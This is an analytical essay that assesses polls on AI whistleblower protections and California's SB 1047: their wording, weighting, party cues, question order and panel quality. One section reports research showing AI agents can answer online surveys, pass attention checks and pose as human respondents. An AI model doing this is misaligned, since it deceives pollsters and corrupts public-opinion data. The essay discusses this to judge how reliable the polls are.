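The polls also sampled different populations. California's electorate is considerably more Democratic than the country's. The national samples were of "voters" in 2024 and "likely voters" in 2026, and AIPI did not say in its 2024 release whom it counted as a voter. This may matter because, in 2026, people who had not voted in the last presidential election were much less supportive.

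The three results also match more closely than polls of this size can measure. Even if true support had been 69% each time, three such polls would all land on the same whole number only about one time in fifty, given the published margins. The exact repetition is therefore a coincidence, whether or not opinion was stable. Results such as 66%, 69% and 72% would have been just as consistent with steady opinion.

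AIPI would have to repeat one of its questions word for word to find out whether opinion is changing. The 2026 question is the obvious choice because its full wording is public. If the new sample were the same size and similarly weighted, a change of less than about 5 or 6 points could be due to chance.

### Age, education and voting

Other divisions in the 2026 poll were much larger than the partisan one. These are the results from AIPI's crosstabs:

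| Group | Respondents | Support | Oppose | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 473 | 71% | 14% | 14% |
| Women | 533 | 67% | 13% | 20% |
| College degree | 320 | 78% | 10% | 13% |
| No college degree | 686 | 64% | 16% | 20% |
| Age 18–34 | 215 | 51% | 29% | 21% |
| Age 35–49 | 282 | 68% | 13% | 20% |
| Age 50–64 | 203 | 74% | 12% | 14% |
| Age 65 and over | 306 | 78% | 6% | 16% |
| Trump voters, 2024 | 367 | 69% | 13% | 18% |
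| Harris voters, 2024 | 394 | 72% | 13% | 15% |
| Did not vote, or voted for someone else | 245 | 51% | 20% | 29% |
| White | 701 | 74% | 10% | 15% |
| Black | 185 | 56% | 17% | 27% |
| Hispanic | 55 | 47% | 37% | 16% |
| Asian or other | 65 | 71% | 5% | 24% |

The gaps between men and women and between Trump and Harris voters are within their margins of error of 8 and 9 points. The 14-point gap by education exceeds its margin of about 8, and the 27-point gap between the youngest and oldest voters exceeds its margin of about 11. Support was 18 points lower among Black voters than among white voters, with a margin of about 11, but part of that gap comes from the 27% of Black respondents who were unsure. The Hispanic figure is based on only 55 people and has a margin of plus or minus 18 points.

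People who had backed neither Trump nor Harris in 2024, most of whom had not voted, were the least certain group, with 29% unsure about the bill. They have little effect on the overall result because AIPI weighted its sample to represent likely voters. Respondents who had not voted, or couldn't say whether they had, made up 18% of the people interviewed but only about 5% of the weighted sample. If Trump voters, Harris voters and everyone else were weighted by their share of the people interviewed, overall support would be about 66%.

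#### Whether young voters are really less supportive

Bad data may partly explain the age gap. Online opt-in panels attract "bogus respondents", who rush through surveys for the reward without trying to answer truthfully. They disproportionately claim to be young or Hispanic, according to Pew Research Center's *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (2026). In Pew's 2023 comparison of polls with known benchmarks, errors for those two groups averaged nearly twice as large as those for the general population. AIPI gave less weight to people who failed attention checks, but Pew found that such trap questions improve the data only somewhat.

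People who pick at random among "support", "oppose" and "not sure" will choose each about a third of the time, which lowers support when it is high and raises opposition when it is low. Among voters under 35, opposition was close to a third on four unrelated proposals: 29% on the whistleblower bill, 32% on compulsory safety testing, 33% on giving the government's AI testing office a legal basis and 35% on a formal review process. Careless answering would produce this pattern, but so would a general dislike of AI regulation.

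Another question in AIPI's report puts a rough limit on how many young respondents could have been answering at random. In that question, 74% of voters under 35 agreed that the most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed "off switch". Agreement could not have been that high if more than about 39% of them had chosen at random, even if all the others agreed. Removing that many random answers from the whistleblower question would raise young voters' support from 51% to about 62%, still well below the 78% among voters over 65. This assumes that careless respondents pick evenly among the options, which they may not. Still, it suggests that bad data could explain a good part of the age gap, but not all of it.

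AIPI did not publish results by age and education together, so it is also unclear how much these differences overlap. The youngest voters were less likely to have degrees than voters in the other age groups, which may explain some of their lower support.

### What the word "bipartisan" may have done

AIPI's 2026 question included the word "bipartisan" and the sponsors' party initials, which political scientists call party cues. Few people have a settled view on whistleblower law, and those without one may approve of a proposal because a party endorses it. Cues from both parties could raise support among both Democrats and Republicans, and would narrow the gap between them if they raised support more in the less supportive party.

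A later AIPI poll suggests that a cue from only one party can have a large effect on support. It asked about the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary pledge signed by Trump and six AI companies, and found support from 88% of Republicans and 60% of Democrats, a gap of 28 points. Republican support was 18 points higher than for the whistleblower bill, and Democratic support was 8 points lower. The poll wasn't an experiment, and the accord also differs from the bill in substance. Some Democrats may have wanted binding rules instead of a pledge. But among the proposals in the June poll that voters were simply asked to support or oppose, the largest party gap was 11 points. The largest gap on any choice between two policies was 17 points, when 73% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans preferred a temporary ban on more powerful AI to no regulation. Trump's name therefore probably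 explains part of the 28-point gap.

Grassley and Coons are far less famous than Trump, and naming them probably had a much smaller effect. Immediately after the whistleblower question, AIPI asked about a bill requiring safety tests before the release of powerful AI systems. That question named no party or sponsor, and 72% of both Democrats and Republicans supported the bill. AIPI presented six other proposals with arguments from each side and no named sponsor, and the gaps between the parties ranged from 1 to 11 points. A 2-point gap on the whistleblower bill would therefore not have been unusual even if AIPI had left the senators out.

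The order of the questions slightly weakens this comparison, because respondents who had just read about a bipartisan bill may have assumed the next one was bipartisan too.

A proper test would randomly assign respondents to versions of the question that name both senators, only Grassley, only Coons, or neither. A sample the size of AIPI's would be much too small. Even with just two versions, the margin of error on the party gap within each half would be about 13 points, so naming the sponsors would have to change the gap by nearly 19 points to be distinguishable from sampling error.

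AIPI's wording was accurate, since the bill has sponsors from both parties, and voters who hear about it in the news will often hear that too. The question is therefore a reasonable measure of how people respond to the bill as its supporters present it, but a worse guide to what they would think if the parties took opposite sides. If Trump attacked the bill, for example, Republican support could fall quickly, and the poll can't be used to estimate how far.

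### The sponsors in Congress

The party balance among voters resembles that among the bill's sponsors, who are three Republican and four Democratic senators. In the House, a Republican and a Democrat wrote the narrower whistleblower section in the June 2026 discussion draft. LawAI says whistleblower protections have "genuine bipartisan appeal" and thinks this gives them some chance of becoming law. It also calls them "minimally burdensome", which could help explain why Republicans who dislike regulation would accept them but is probably not the main attraction for Republican voters, among whom compulsory safety testing was at least as popular.

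Only seven of the 100 senators sponsor the bill, and sponsors are a bill's keenest supporters. Neither a committee nor the full Senate has held a recorded vote on it that would show how the other 93 divide.

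## How far the polls can be trusted

AIPI ran all three polls, and it campaigns for the kind of law it asks about. In a note attached to its August 2024 release, AIPI says its core mission is to show that the public "has valid concerns" about AI. It also says that the field needs an organisation to "both gauge and shape public opinion", and that it hopes to pressure lawmakers into acting. Daniel Colson, its founder and executive director, used the August results to apply that pressure, calling them an "undeniable public mandate" for SB 1047 without the companies' changes.

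An advocacy group that runs polls can still report the numbers honestly, and it has a reason to if it wants lawmakers to believe it. But it also chooses what to ask, how to describe the issue and which results to publish. AIPI was much more open about its results in 2026 than in 2024. In 2026 it released the wording of 35 questions, including some with awkward results for a group worried about catastrophe. For instance, only 21% preferred a temporary ban on more powerful AI to safety rules. For June 2024, readers have only the findings that AIPI chose for its release.

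### One bill, several descriptions

The 2024 dispute over AIPI's wording concerned SB 1047 as a whole, not its whistleblower clause. AIPI's *SB 1047 Survey* (2024), the July poll, described the bill to Californians as requiring safety tests and making developers liable if their models caused catastrophic harm and they had not taken "appropriate precautions". Few people will defend a company that skipped appropriate precautions. In August, AIPI's version of the opponents' case included the accusation that the bill's supporters were fear-mongering, which insults the supporters without identifying a drawback of the bill.

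The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, commissioned a far more slanted question that month. The American Prospect printed it in full. Respondents read that small startups might pay tens of millions of dollars in fines for not carrying out orders from "state bureaucrats" and that companies might leave California, but they read no argument in favour of the bill. 28% supported it and 46% opposed it. The magazine pointed out that the bill applied only to developers spending more than $100 million on training a model. A Democratic strategist with no connection to the bill told the magazine that the Chamber's question was "really badly biased" and AIPI's was much fairer, though AIPI's choice of arguments was debatable.

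In September AIPI wrote a new poll with Dean Ball, a serious opponent of the bill. AIPI's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll* calls him an economist in its headline, but its biography of him describes a policy researcher at George Mason University's Mercatus Center who wrote about AI, political theory and public finance. He favoured AI development and was sceptical of regulating it. According to 80,000 Hours, he later became the main staff writer of the White House's AI Action Plan.

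AIPI presented the joint poll as an answer to criticism of earlier research but did not name the critics. The blog Astral Codex Ten instead describes it as the supporters' answer to the Chamber's poll, and both accounts may be right.

The new question differed from July's in three ways. It described the bill's burdens as well as its purpose, mentioning audits, certification, a new state board and lawsuits by the Attorney General. It put the opponents' argument before the supporters'. And it gave the opponents a serious argument, that the bill could concentrate power in the AI industry by harming open-source developers, whose work matters for competition and safety research. Among 1,018 likely California voters surveyed on 13 and 14 September, 62% supported the bill and 25% opposed it.

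| Poll on SB 1047, 2024 | What respondents heard | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIPI, July | Tests and liability, with arguments from both sides | 59% | 20% |
| Chamber of Commerce, August | Fines, bureaucrats and departing companies, with no argument in favour | 28% | 46% |
| YouGov for Economic Security Project Action, September (national) | Tests and safeguards, with no argument against | 78% | 12% |
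| AIPI and Ball, September | Agreed description, with arguments from both sides | 62% | 25% |

Results differed by 50 points between the two one-sided questions and by 3 points between the two that gave both sides. AIPI's 2026 whistleblower question also gave both sides, which is a good reason to give it more weight than a question that only praised the bill. AIPI had also found 65% support for SB 1047 in early August, so writing the question with an opponent of the bill made no detectable difference in polls of this size.

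Later questions in the joint poll produced less reassuring results. When AIPI and Ball set out longer arguments, 54% agreed more with the supporters and 28% with the opponents. When they named prominent people on each side, among them Geoffrey Hinton and Elon Musk for the bill and Nancy Pelosi against it, the split was 48% to 33%. These figures don't measure a fall in support, because agreeing with one side isn't the same as supporting the bill, but they do suggest that a comfortable majority can shrink once voters hear specific opposition. Nobody has asked voters a similar series of questions about whistleblower protections.

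AIPI lists no whistleblower question among the joint poll's findings, so Ball never approved the August question that asked people to choose between "broad" and "narrow" protection, or any question like the 2026 one.

AIPI's own 2026 results show how much the alternative offered can affect support. AIPI asked twice about banning new data centres from the respondent's community, describing the ban the same way each time. Support was 57% when the alternative was data centres with no AI rules, and 38% when it was data centres with safety rules. The whistleblower question offered no alternative proposal. If AIPI had offered a law protecting only reports of lawbreaking, some of the 69% might have preferred it, and the same 19-point drop would have left support for the bill at 50%.

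### Who answers an opt-in survey

For the 2026 poll, AIPI used opt-in panels supplied by Cint Exchange, a marketplace where researchers buy survey responses.

The managers of a probability-based panel choose whom to invite, so people can't join simply because they like surveys or want the money. AP-NORC's *July 2026 Methodology* (2026) describes one such panel, which selects households at random from a list covering about 97% of US households, then contacts them by post, email and telephone and in person. Each household has a known chance of selection, but many refuse, so the panel isn't perfect.

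Weighting can fix only the imbalances a pollster measures. AIPI weighted its 2026 sample by gender, race, education, age and 2024 vote. If people on these panels distrust large companies more than other people of the same age, education and politics, the whistleblower result will be too high, and weighting by those variables will not correct it. The methodology note for YouGov's SB 1047 poll says its margin of error does not account for this kind of selection bias.

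AIPI replies that it tested its panels in 2023 by paying YouGov to repeat some of its questions with identical wording. It says the results "tracked closely", but its report gives no figures. The comparison is useful evidence that AIPI's supplier wasn't producing unusual results. However, YouGov also relies on volunteers, so the two firms could share a bias that the comparison wouldn't detect. The comparison also doesn't test the wording, since both firms used the same questions.

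#### A warning sign among the young

In AIPI's 2026 poll, 41% of voters under 35 were more concerned than excited about AI, against 73% of those 65 and over. Surveys with random recruitment give a different picture of young people. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's probability-based panel of adults that summer, 47% of people aged 18 to 29 expected AI to affect the country negatively, against 30% of those 65 and over. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) found that 47% of young adults thought AI does more harm than good, compared with 39% of all adults.

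The two polls asked different questions, and AIPI surveyed likely voters, who are not typical of young people in general. But the polls also differ on whether younger people are more supportive of regulation. In AIPI's poll, 50% of voters under 35 preferred compulsory government review of advanced models, against 65% of all voters. In Annenberg's, 74% of the youngest adults thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, slightly more than the 70% of the oldest.

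This and the signs of careless answering are reasons to doubt AIPI's finding that 51% of voters under 35 support the whistleblower bill.

### Careless people and automated respondents

Careless answers probably lowered the overall result as well. If a tenth of AIPI's weighted sample in June 2026 chose their answers at random, support among everyone else was about 73%, compared with 69% overall.

Pollsters try to catch inattentive respondents with attention checks, such as an instruction to choose a particular answer. AIPI's report does not include how many respondents failed its checks or how much AIPI reduced their weight. Respondents can also pass a check and still rush through the other questions.

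AI-generated answers are a newer problem. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an AI agent that answered surveys coherently and passed a wide range of quality checks. *How online studies must increase their defences against AI* explains that researchers designed attention checks to catch inattentive people, and a language model can easily follow an instruction buried in a question. Human respondents may also be using chatbots to help them answer. In a pilot study reported in *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research*, 45% of participants copied or pasted something on a page with an open-ended question, though people also copy text for other reasons. Respondents have little to gain from consulting a chatbot on a multiple-choice question like AIPI's.

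Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, think the evidence doesn't justify the level of alarm about AI agents corrupting polls. They distinguish between a person who gets help from a chatbot, an agent that completes a survey when someone gives it the link, and an agent that joins a panel and maintains a false identity without human help. Westwood showed that an agent could complete a survey, but to corrupt a real poll, agents would also have to build a credible account history and evade checks on their devices and behaviour, in large enough numbers to change the result. Westwood also withheld his code, so others can't reproduce the test.

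The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, which had published Westwood's paper, rejected the reply. One of the reply's authors works for the survey platform Prolific, and another used to advise the company. Their objection is still sound, because showing that an agent can pass a survey doesn't show how many do. But it is less reassuring about AIPI's poll, because the safeguards they describe belong to platforms such as Prolific and CloudResearch, which deal with the same respondents over time, while AIPI bought its sample through an exchange.

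Automated respondents could inflate the measured support, because a chatbot posing as an ordinary voter might well give the answer that sounds respectable, in this case supporting whistleblower protections. But even if every automated respondent backed the bill, they would have to make up 38% of the weighted sample for support among real voters to be as low as 50%. The 2024 polls were probably much less exposed, because AI agents were then far less able to complete a survey unaided.

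### What respondents had just been asked

Earlier questions can change the answers to later ones. In December 2008, Pew Research Center found that 88% of Americans were dissatisfied with the state of the country when they had just been asked about President George W. Bush's performance, compared with 78% when they hadn't.

The whistleblower question was number 30 in AIPI's 2026 poll. Before reaching it, respondents had read repeatedly about cyberattacks, biological weapons and nuclear attacks in questions on government safety reviews. According to the AIPI questionnaire, they were then asked three questions in a row about keeping AI under control:

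- In question 18, 84% agreed that there is "a serious risk of losing control" of more powerful AI systems and that Congress should ensure it is addressed.
- In question 19, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control over it.
- In question 20, 86% agreed that the most powerful systems should have a guaranteed "off switch".

A voter who has just agreed that the danger is serious will find it natural to protect employees who warn about it, because the danger is fresh in her mind and she may want her answers to be consistent. Outside the poll, she might hear the bill presented as a dispute between a company and an employee, with no mention of losing control of AI.

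AIPI describes its question order as neutral, which is hard to accept if every respondent saw the questions in the published order. The questionnaire does not show whether AIPI shuffled them. If AIPI did, the control questions would have influenced only some of the answers about whistleblowers.

The order of the questions probably raised support for the whistleblower bill somewhat, but there are two reasons not to overstate the effect. First, nine questions separated the off switch from the bill, and some of them gave reasons to oppose it. Question 22, about stopping foreign governments from getting "proprietary AI technology", may have made respondents more alert to leaks. Second, respondents weren't approving everything by the time they reached the bill. Support for shared international standards, in question 29 immediately before it, was only 55%. The size of the effect can't be calculated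 from this poll, though AIPI could have measured it by asking half the sample about whistleblowers first.

### Agreement bias and instant opinions

Some people tend to agree with whatever statement a pollster reads to them, out of politeness or to save effort. Survey researchers call this acquiescence, or agreement bias. The three control questions were open to this bias because respondents saw one statement and no argument against it. Question 18 also asked them to accept two claims at once, that the risk is serious and that Congress should deal with it.

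The whistleblower question was less likely to prompt automatic agreement, because it gave an argument for each side and didn't ask respondents to agree with a statement. Someone who wanted an easy answer could still pick "support". The difference in format could account for part of the gap between the 86% for off switches and the 69% for whistleblower protections, so these figures don't show that voters care much more about off switches.

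In its 2020 poll on whistleblowers, Marist asked people to agree or disagree with a statement about protecting federal employees, and 86% supported protection. On corporate fraud, Marist let people say whether stronger laws were an immediate priority or could wait. Whistleblower Network News reports that at most 29% of adults called them an immediate priority.

Few of AIPI's respondents are likely to have had an opinion on S. 1792 before they read about it, and AIPI did not ask whether they had heard of it. People will give opinions even when they know very little about the subject. In *Pseudo-Opinions on Public Affairs*, Bishop, Oldendick and colleagues (1980) asked residents of the Cincinnati area about a "Public Affairs Act" that did not exist, and about a third took a side.

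AIPI's respondents were in a better position because they were given a description of a real bill. Their answers are genuine reactions to that description, but the reactions may not last. Annenberg interviewed 1,241 people in early 2026 and again about four months later, and measured how closely each person's two answers matched. A score of 1 means that everyone kept the same position relative to everyone else, and 0 means that the earlier answers don't help predict the later ones. The score was 0.64 for AI's expected effect on the country and 0.55 for building data centres nearby. Part of the movement on data centres was a real change, since opposition rose from 49% to 61%. But many people changed their answers about AI's effect on the country even though the share expecting harm fell only from 42% to 39%.

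People's opinions about an obscure employment bill are probably less settled than their opinions about AI in general. If AIPI repeated its question, the result might well be close to 69% again even though many people had switched sides. Campaigners on either side would then have many voters they could win over.

### What random-sample surveys have asked

No probability-based survey of Americans appears to have included a question about legal protection for AI whistleblowers. There is no such question in Annenberg's questionnaires or in Gallup's published accounts of its AI polls.

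These surveys do show that the public mood AIPI found isn't unique to opt-in panels. Gallup found that only 27% of Americans trust businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly, down from 31% a year earlier, though the question covers all businesses that use AI, not just those that develop it. In *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, Vigers and Lall report another Gallup survey in which 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. Gallup did not ask which rules they had in mind.

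Distrust of companies makes support for whistleblowers more likely but doesn't guarantee it. A person may think that an AI company cuts corners and also that an employee who accuses it has a grudge. People may also not be eager for the government to receive the reports. In the survey that Vigers and Lall describe, 72% wanted independent experts to test AI systems before release, and only 48% wanted the government to do it. The "right to warn" signatories asked for a channel to an independent organisation as well as to regulators. The published AIPI questions don't offer voters that choice.

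Annenberg also found a wide party gap on regulation, with 80% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans saying the government had done too little to regulate AI. Whistleblower protection may divide people less than regulation does, because it leaves companies free to build what they like. But AIPI reported small party gaps on most of its regulatory proposals too, so its small gap on whistleblowers should be treated with caution, and a random sample might find a wider one.

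### Approving of whistleblowers in principle

Whistleblowing can look both fair and disloyal. *The Whistleblower's Dilemma and the Fairness–Loyalty Tradeoff* (Waytz, Dungan and Young, 2013) reports five studies of how people weigh fairness against loyalty. Participants who valued fairness more than loyalty were more willing to report someone's unethical behaviour. Writing about the importance of fairness also made people more willing to report than writing about loyalty did. In another part of the research, 74 people described a time when they had reported wrongdoing and 61 described a time when they had kept quiet. Those who had reported used ten times as many words about fairness and justice, while those who had kept quiet used twice as many about loyalty.

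These studies measured people's willingness to report others, not their support for a law, but they are relevant to AIPI's 2026 question. The supporters' argument in that question appealed to fairness, but the opponents' argument made no appeal to loyalty, with no mention of colleagues who might lose their jobs or the trust a team needs to discuss its mistakes openly. Such an appeal might have reduced support for the bill.

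Loyalty should also matter more when an employee goes outside the company, because calling a reporter exposes her colleagues publicly, while warning her manager gives the company a chance to fix the problem. A pollster could measure how much this matters to voters by describing the same engineer to every respondent and randomly varying whether she goes to her manager, a regulator or a newspaper.

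The case of Edward Snowden shows that people can approve of a disclosure without approving of the person who made it. Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency, gave journalists classified documents about surveillance in 2013. Pew Research Center surveyed 1,512 adults that June, days after his name became public. It found that 49% thought the leak served the public interest and 44% thought it did harm, while 54% wanted the government to prosecute him and 38% did not. So at least 11% of respondents thought the leak served the public interest but did not oppose prosecuting him.

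Snowden is an extreme comparison because he gave state secrets to the press and then left the country, whereas S. 1792 protects confidential reports to officials. His case is closer to the public leaks in AIPI's June 2024 question, which is another reason to treat that 69% as the least firm of the three figures. AIPI's respondents were also judging an unnamed employee with no history and no accuser. In a real dispute, such as the one over OpenAI's dismissal of its safety executive, they would hear the company's side as well.
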